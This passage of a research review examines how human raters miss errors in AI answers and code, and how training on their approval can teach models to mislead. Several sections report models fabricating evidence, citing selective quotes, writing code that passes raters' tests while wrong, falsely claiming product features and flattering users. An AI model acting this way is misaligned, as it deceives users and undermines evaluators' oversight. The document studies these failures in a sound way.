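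Steyvers and colleagues also found that people were more confident in AI answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Answers without an explanation were single sentences of about nine words that gave the answer and the model's level of confidence.

Longer explanations did not help people recognize correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50, and people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A 115-word explanation takes about half a minute to read, so excessive length probably wasn't the problem. People seem to have mistaken a longer explanation for a sign of accuracy.

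None of these experiments tested whether length hides errors. To test this, researchers could plant the same errors in short and long versions of a text and vary how much time raters have. If raters miss more errors in the long version, but the difference disappears when they have more time, then length made the text harder to check. This effect is likely to matter more for a long research report than for a 755-word review.

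### When raters prefer less

Some raters dislike extra length. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers often gave conciseness as a reason for their choice. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote two versions of the same answer, one of which exaggerated length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. There were 100 pairs for each of these five features. Three people compared each pair, and the result was the majority's choice.

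Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12, so people slightly preferred the plainer version. However, they tended to favor answers that used lists, so the average for the other four features must be below −0.12. People chose the flattering version only about half the time.

The researchers also examined 2,500 existing comparisons of the kind developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The preference for lists was stronger in the rewritten pairs, where the content stayed roughly the same, and jargon did worse there than in the existing comparisons. Jargon may do better in ordinary comparisons because answers that contain technical terms also tend to be better in other ways.

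Changing a text's length without changing its substance is hard, and imperfect rewriting could explain some of the disagreement between studies. For this reason, *JudgmentBench* (2026) could not separate length bias from differences in substance when it reversed which of two outputs was longer and had annotators judge them again.

How the texts were shown may matter too. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants compared two versions of one answer side by side, so they could see that the longer one added little. They were also told to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choice in detail. Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators saw only one version of each review and had to work out how much of it was padding. Raters who compare two AI answers usually face the same difficulty, because the answers differ in content as well as length. Showing evaluators both versions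 of the same review would test whether a direct comparison removes the advantage of padding.

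## Programs and programming answers read by human reviewers

The errors that readers of a summary miss are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of them. Missed errors are easier to study in programs, because a researcher can put a bug into working code and see whether a reviewer reports it, or run tests to check whether a program works. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, but the test results don't depend on how the code looks to a reader.

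Ordinary company records can't show how much reviewers miss. A company can count the defects its reviewers report per line of code, but this number combines two others:

$$\frac{\text{defects reported}}{\text{lines}} = \frac{\text{defects present}}{\text{lines}} \times \text{share of defects caught}$$

Suppose reviewers report 10 defects per thousand lines in small changes and 5 in large ones. They may be catching a smaller share of the defects in large changes, or large changes may have fewer defects per line, perhaps because much of the code is routine. Planting bugs helps researchers distinguish these explanations, because they then know how many defects there were to find.

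### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested contractors from the pool whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a reported median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the study.

One contractor added a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. Contractors also had to check that a model reviewing the code missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

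In the paper's example, a function should return several separate empty lists. The contractor replaces the correct line with a shorter one that returns the same list several times. Both versions print a row of empty lists, so a reviewer who runs the function once and looks at the output will see nothing wrong. The bug appears only when someone adds an item to one list and it turns up in all of them.

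Another contractor then reviewed the program and wrote a critique. Reviewers could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline tasks, and did so 4% of the time. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, although most answers were only a few hundred tokens long. Contractors who had the description of the bug then rated how clearly each critique pointed it out, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the critique.

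ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than unaided contractors did, and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, caught even more. The paper shows the catch rates only as unlabeled bars in a chart. The choice of bugs should, if anything, have favored people, because contractors tried to plant bugs that a model sometimes missed.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to how few comments they wrote, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Writing few comments complicates the comparison with models. A reviewer who describes two real problems and stops gets no credit if the planted bug is a third, while a model that lists many possible problems is more likely to include it.

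The study also used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier rater had caught. These were less severe and easier for people to find. Neither set can be used to estimate how often contractors miss ChatGPT's ordinary bugs, because the planted bugs were unusually subtle and the natural ones exclude any that the first rater missed.

### What model critiques changed

Some contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT, which they could edit, cut or extend. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often.

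| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's critique | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

OpenAI's announcement *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted critique, where chance would give 50%. It doesn't measure how many more bugs people caught.

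A useful critique can also mislead. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT correctly reported this security hole. It also warned that opening files in read mode could create vulnerabilities, but McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of this and other points. A rater who believed every comment would lower the score partly for reasons that don't matter, and OpenAI acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes lead its raters to make mistakes. GPT-4's suggestions had a similar drawback for readers of story summaries.

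CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

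The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and contractors may have accepted some false reports. Still, a top score from one rater seems to be weak evidence that an answer has no serious flaw, even with a second rater's approval.

### Agreement on a named bug and on an overall choice

Contractors agreed much more on whether a critique named a specified bug than on its other qualities, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for real, low-rated ChatGPT answers that came without a description of a known bug. They agreed significantly more on the overall choice when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it.

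The question about a named bug is easier because the rater only has to compare the critique with a short description. To choose the better critique overall, the rater must also judge which complaints are true and how much each matters. McAleese and colleagues give the example of choosing between a critique that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim and one that makes only two minor complaints.

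Raters agreed more when they had a description of the bug, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from uncertainty about the facts rather than different values. But the planted bugs were also more severe, which may have made the choice clearer. The researchers broke ties at random, so two raters who both saw no difference between two critiques would count as disagreeing half the time. Agreement about a bug that someone has already described is also weak evidence that raters would have found it themselves.

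In a separate experiment, contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as problems got harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly.

The team had looked for difficult pairs. They generated many solutions to each hard problem until some passed, and the critic then failed to spot the bugs in the others. So the experiment shows that people can struggle to tell correct programs from incorrect ones by reading them, but not how common such hard-to-judge programs are. The ban on running code also made the task harder than ordinary review. OpenAI later trained an automated reviewer that could run code and search the whole project, and reports that it found more real problems and raised fewer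 false alarms with these abilities.

### Wrong answers that programmers preferred

Programmers often need an explanation as well as code, and a good explanation can make wrong code look right. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked 517 answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52%. Of the code errors, 48% involved wrong logic, 39% involved misused or nonexistent functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running.

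Twelve people, eleven students and one software engineer, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers drew the questions from a set of eight, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and showed both answers in the same format. Participants could run code and search the web, but couldn't consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question. They covered about five questions each in 20 minutes, which left about four minutes per question to read and check two answers.

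Participants failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants saw each question equally often and their preferences had nothing to do with correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would be wrong. The actual figure was 77%, which gives no sign that they chose ChatGPT mainly when it was right. With only 56 comparisons, the difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that they favored wrong answers either.

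In interviews, seven of the twelve participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were complete and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but a study this small could easily fail to detect one. Participants were most likely to miss errors they could check only by running code or reading long documentation.

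Ten participants named correctness as the main influence on their preferences. When they chose wrong answers, it was therefore probably usually because they failed to identify the correct ones, not because they knowingly put clarity ahead of accuracy. Still, four said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

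The study can't separate the effects of length and polish. Across the 517 questions, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human ones 214, but the two sets also differed in tone, structure and accuracy. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so their 52% error rate isn't evidence of how often current models err.

### Professional developers and planted faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with more experienced reviewers, 29 developers who had programmed for an average of 11 years. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, into which the researchers had put 48 faults in total. Most of the faults made code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or comments that didn't match what the program did. About a fifth of the faults in the Java programs and a third in the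 Python programs affected how the program worked. For example, one program used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions, for a total of 72 reviews. Without help, developers reported a median of 50% of the planted faults. When they started from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), the median was again 50%, even though those reviews already listed 42% of the faults on average.

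This is surprisingly little benefit. Suppose developers had searched as thoroughly as before and added ChatGPT's findings to their own. If each fault had a 50% chance of being found by a developer and, independently, a 42% chance of being found by ChatGPT, together they would have found

$$1 - (1 - 0.50)(1 - 0.42) = 71\%$$

of them. The real figure would probably be lower, because people and ChatGPT tend to find the same easy faults. But it also seems that ChatGPT's review replaced part of the developers' own search. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371, mostly in places it had already pointed out.

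Developers kept about seven of the nine issues in a typical ChatGPT review, so their final reviews were longer, but the additional issues were mostly minor. They saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews. In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted fault and told them it was automatically generated. Developers usually kept the entire list.

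The quality of the initial review may explain why McAleese and colleagues found a benefit and Tufano and colleagues did not. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors, so starting from its critique helped them, whereas ChatGPT's reviews in the later experiment found no more than the developers did alone. In both studies, people added relatively little to what they were given. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that relying too much on AI makes review shallower.

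Security flaws are also easy to miss. In a 2013 experiment, thirty paid developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and years of experience made no detectable difference in Tufano and colleagues' study either.

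Human reviewers also leave out problems in everyday code review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 240 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before they become part of a program. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful issues that the reviewers had not mentioned.

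### The size of a change

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length. Tufano and colleagues found that developers were least likely to report faults in the two largest programs, after adjusting for the type of fault and the kind of help. The odds of reporting a fault were about 87% lower for one of them than for a small program that generates mazes, but the difference for the other was not statistically significant. Length could explain the lower reporting, but the programs also did different things and contained different faults.

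Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, note that earlier research links defect detection to a change's size, how widely it is spread across files, and how it is presented. These features often occur together, so isolating the effect of length would require planting the same bug in shorter and longer versions of a program, as with prose.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or by AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This isn't evidence about length, because complex code can be short.

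The result for labels contrasts with what developers report. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones. These respondents may be describing what they think they should do, or they may review whole pull requests at work more carefully than single revisions in an experiment.

Data from real projects show how much attention reviewers give to changes, but not how many defects they miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the AI-assisted ones. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. Reviewers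 may have become less thorough, but this measure also falls if changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each.

Agarwal and colleagues found a different trend in public GitHub projects. By early 2026, the share of agent-written changes merged without any human review had fallen from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the 14% typical of human-written changes. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or the author.

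## Training a model on human approval

Training a model on human approval makes it produce more of the kinds of output that raters approve of. If a rater overlooks a bug or trusts a confident tone, that mistake can therefore affect much of what the model writes later, beyond the one output the rater misjudged.

### Approval without correctness

Suppose raters accept or reject each output as correct. If $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and $f$ the false positive rate, then

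$$\text{approval} = c \times a + (1 - c) \times f$$

For example, if half the outputs are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 60.5%. If training then makes the wrong outputs convincing enough that raters accept 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 72.5%. The model is still correct half the time, but anyone who tracks only approval will think it has improved.

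Replacing a wrong output with a correct one raises the chance of approval from $f$ to $a$, so the reward for being correct is $a - f$. In the example, this reward falls from 39 percentage points before training to 15 afterwards. If raters accept right and wrong outputs equally often, the reward is zero, and a model can gain more approval only by becoming more convincing.

### How training amplifies a small bias

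Even a slight preference for wrong answers among raters can matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how a bias in people's preferences grows during training. Developers usually reward a model for high-scoring outputs but penalize it for moving far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the output's reward and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

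Suppose a model gives a polished wrong answer to a question 20% of the time and a plain correct answer the other 80%. If raters prefer the wrong answer in 55% of comparisons, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Training then raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 41% with $\beta = 5$, and to 65% with $\beta = 10$. If raters instead prefer the correct answer 55% of the time, the same training cuts the share of wrong answers to 8% and 3%, respectively. So even very noisy raters can train a good model if they favor correct answers on balance.

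Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for a bias toward agreeing with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. They generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the user got the higher average reward. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on the prompts where agreement earned the higher average reward, and rarer on the others. These tests measured reward models rather than raters, so some of the bias may come from how the reward models learned rather than from the people whose choices they imitate.

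Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attribute such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

Developers can easily miss this kind of bias. They commonly check a reward model by how well it predicts preferences that weren't used in training, but those preferences contain the same errors as the training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports a more extreme case in which experimenters swapped people's recorded choices. People often accepted choices they had never made, and standard measures of reward models did not detect the corrupt data.

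### A test with timed raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs from models before and after training. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the passage would take about 16 minutes at 240 words a minute, so evaluators could check only parts of it. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

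The researchers used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The models first learned to imitate example arguments or solutions, and then trained on one of three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- A general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' replies to their own prompts.
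- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest of the problem's official tests, and 0 otherwise.

No large collection of human verdicts on programs was available, so this part of the training used no human judgment. The third reward, based on two tests, was used instead because it resembled human checking. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. Passing all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem, had a correlation of 0.49 with those verdicts.

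Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in practice rounds, including some who agreed with whatever argument the model produced. They paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell evaluators which model had produced an output. They sampled 250 questions for each dataset.

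| Training reward | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | Little | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

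In all three setups, approval rose without a matching rise in correctness. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. If about half the answers were right, these figures imply that evaluators accepted roughly 55% of right answers before training and a little under half afterwards. They had become more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, so a model could have lost approval by being correct. With the general reward, the same calculation suggests that evaluators became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

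These estimates are rough. To compare the models on the same questions, Wen and colleagues measured false positives only on questions that both models got wrong, which left about 100 in each setup. They also counted unsure evaluators as rejecting the output. But an increase of 18 to 24 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance in samples of this size.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question-answering setups and for nine of the ten who judged programs, although that last result was barely significant with so few people.

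The study doesn't show how much the time limits contributed. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent about 50 minutes reviewing a program, and evaluators with that much time might have caught more of these errors. Evaluators also gave only one verdict on each output, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether evaluators who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead.

### More convincing arguments and less readable programs

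The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. At first, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed, but after training it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model invented statistics on the economic benefits of open access to defend a wrong answer about the finances of open-access journals, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of them. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

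The arguments became more consistent too. The untrained model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, so a reader could reject the argument without looking at the passage. Training removed many such contradictions without making the answers more accurate. This improved the writing, but it took away a clue that evaluators had relied on.

After training, the model's wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests more often. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator tried. Wrong programs from the trained model also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made errors harder to find by reading. Evaluators often looked first for code that might fail on unusual inputs, such as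 a line that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind.

The model had learned to pass two simple tests, and the evaluators wrote similar ones. The evaluators' tests were not used in training, and nobody rewarded the model for complicated code.

### What the reward models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code for the question-answering experiments and found that neither reward model received the passage. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the model's response, so they could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether the passage supported it. Such a reward model will give right and wrong answers nearly the same scores, so $a - f$ in the formula is close to zero.

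The model being trained received only a small part of each passage because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it. Correctness was unlikely to improve much under these conditions.

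The original paper doesn't explain either restriction. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it omits the passage from the other model's inputs too, so a reader couldn't have inferred much from the omission.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

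They attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their own runs contradicts this. When they restricted the inputs again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. Changing the model or the prompts was therefore enough to remove it. The original result seems fragile, though it isn't clear which change mattered more.

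The repeat also had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, evaluators accept 80% of right answers both before and after training, and the false positive rate still rises from 41% to 65%. The share of approved answers that are wrong then falls from 35% to 24%. Users would be better off overall, even though each wrong answer would be harder to catch. If the false positive rate stayed at 41%, the share would fall to 17%.

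Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply posted with the critique on LessWrong, an online forum. They say they intended the rewards to be flawed, and that they never told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters can't check a long article in a short time. They also say many developers shorten inputs to save computing power.

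The reply is partly persuasive, since raters do often judge text without checking the source. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do, and the evaluators in this study were right somewhat more often than chance before training. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence that a model trained to satisfy a poorly informed judge can also mislead people, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this.

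The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism, because the reward came from running the code. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the model without these limits. It is also unclear how closely training on real verdicts would resemble training on two fixed tests. Some evaluators would read the code or try an unusual input, so training on their verdicts would have done more to reward good code and correct handling of such inputs.

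### Approval before the outcome is known

An experiment that leaves raters without some information can be realistic. Someone who asks a shopping assistant about a television, for example, often can't verify the answer until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this situation. The assistant could see each product's features, while the customer could see the price at most. A larger language model played the customer, chose whether to buy and rated the service.

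The researchers also scored each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that lacked what the customer wanted scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. When the simulated customer gave a rating right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while the average purchase score fell below zero. One trained assistant told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, training improved both satisfaction and purchase scores.

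*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on immediate ratings changed the assistant's claims. The table shows how often a version of it based on Llama 3 told customers that a product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
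| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant made the false claim about two-thirds of the time even though it had the correct information. This result is clearer than those from Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, where the model often lacked the information it needed. However, the models were again small and the raters in training were simulated, so the experiment shows what such ratings reward but not how often real customers would give them.

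People may also find it hard to penalize misleading language consistently. *Machine Bullshit* asked people to identify empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and statements that were true but misleading. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Rewards that a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has good tests, developers can reward correctness directly instead of asking raters. A perfect check would reject every wrong output, so a model would get no reward for making a wrong output more convincing.

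Wen and colleagues also trained their models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. If this training used the same shortened passages, the restricted view of the passage did not prevent all improvement, which suggests that the reward was a large part of the original problem.

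Approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to write better arguments, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Approval can therefore fail to rise when a model improves, as well as rise when it hasn't.

Training with a checkable reward can still reinforce errors that the check misses. Under the two-test reward for programs, a wrong program that passed both tests received as much reward as a correct one. Developers now rely heavily on checkable rewards for mathematics and programming, though they rarely publish how they divide training between these and human preferences. No program can fully check whether a long report is clear or emphasizes the right points, so training for such qualities still depends on judgments by people or by models that imitate human judgment.

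Training a model with an accurate check of its final answers may still not make it honest about its failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines models trained with an automatic check and sorts their wrong answers into those that admit failure, those that end without admitting it, and those that claim success. Rewarding only correct answers treats all three the same, but a reader is much more likely to believe the third. An added training method reduced both kinds of undisclosed failure in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it was less effective against false claims of success than against answers that ended without admitting failure.

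## Judging clause by clause and training on the result

Developers can ask people to judge an output in small pieces rather than as a whole, for example by asking whether the source supports each clause. They can then average these judgments, called decomposed feedback, into a score or train a model on them directly. This works only if people judge small pieces more reliably than whole outputs, and if the combined judgments reflect what readers care about.

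### The same summaries scored in two ways

Few researchers have asked raters to judge a text in small pieces. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, defined as averaging at least 150 words. People evaluated such summaries in only 44 of the papers. In 37 of those, raters judged the whole summary at once, either on a Likert-type scale (24 papers) or by comparing two summaries (13). Six papers had raters judge smaller units. Only 12 of the 44 reported inter-annotator agreement, so it was hard to tell from these papers whether the choice of unit mattered.

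Krishna and colleagues compared both kinds of score on 120 summaries, which averaged a little over 200 words. Some were of English science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and the others were of biomedical articles from PubMed. People had written some of the summaries, and early summarization models had written the rest.

For the whole-output judgments, three raters each gave a summary one score for faithfulness. For the clause-level scores, the researchers cut each summary at conjunctions and punctuation, and three raters marked each piece as supported by the source or not. A rater's score for a summary with $n$ clauses is

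$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the rater marks clause $i$ as supported and 0 otherwise. A rater who accepts 17 of 20 clauses gives the summary 0.85, or 85 points out of 100.

The table shows the average standard deviation between raters, in points out of 100. This is roughly how far a typical rater's score is from the average for the same summary.

| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Clause averages |
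|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

### Why averaging narrows the spread

Much of this improvement is what arithmetic would predict. Suppose a rater misjudges each clause 10% of the time. A single yes-or-no judgment then has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, or 30 points. If the summary has 20 clauses and the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of the average is

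$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.067$$

or about 6.7 points. The rater is no better at judging a clause than before, but mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Mistakes cancel much less if one makes another more likely. For example, a rater who has confused two characters may misjudge every clause about them. If the correlation between mistakes on any two clauses is 0.2, the standard deviation for 20 clauses rises to 14.7 points, and it would never fall below 13.4 however long the summary was.

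Averaging also doesn't remove bias. If a summary is 90% faithful and the rater is wrong about one clause in ten, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A summary that is 80% faithful gets 74%. The better summary still scores higher, but both scores are too low and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 8. Judging more clauses would reduce the random variation in the scores but wouldn't bring their averages closer to the true values.

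Averaging can't reveal errors that all raters miss, either. If 4 of 20 clauses are unfaithful and all three raters overlook the same two, each gives the summary 90 points when it deserves 80, and the spread between their scores is zero. The freelancers who marked story summaries sentence by sentence all missed some of the same errors.

### Other reasons for the difference

The two methods compared in *LongEval* differed in more than the size of the unit being judged. On SQuALITY, where the spread fell most, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with different raters, who had also helped to create the dataset. Those raters scored summaries from 1 to 100, and two people can agree about every error in a summary but still score it 60 and 80. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of score themselves, but again used different raters for each, because marking clauses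 might have influenced the overall scores.

The PubMed scale probably added to the spread too. The paper describes a five-point scale, but the instructions asked for scores from 0 to 5, so neighboring scores are either 25 or 20 points apart when converted to a 100-point scale. If two raters agree and the third is one step away, the standard deviation is around 12 points, about what the study found. A rater who changes one verdict out of 20 moves a clause average by only 5 points.

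Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, the human summaries came first and the same model came last under both. Clause averages gave narrower confidence intervals, but the researchers calculated these by resampling the raters, so the intervals are another measure of the same spread among raters. For someone who only wanted to know which of the three systems was best, rating whole summaries would have given the same answer with less work.

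A smaller spread also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and nobody had an independent list of the errors in the 120 summaries. The best evidence on accuracy is a separate test in which freelancers correctly classified 93% of a set of 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses. Showing them the relevant passages of the source didn't help, even when the researchers had picked the passages by hand (92%). However, the planted errors were swapped names and negations, which are probably easier to catch than a subtle change of meaning. Nobody took the same test by judging whole summaries, so the results don't show which method finds more errors.

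The choice of raters mattered, because dividing a summary into clauses did not make up for raters who couldn't or didn't check them. In a similar screening test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records and a special qualification from the site were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

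### Marking only some of the clauses

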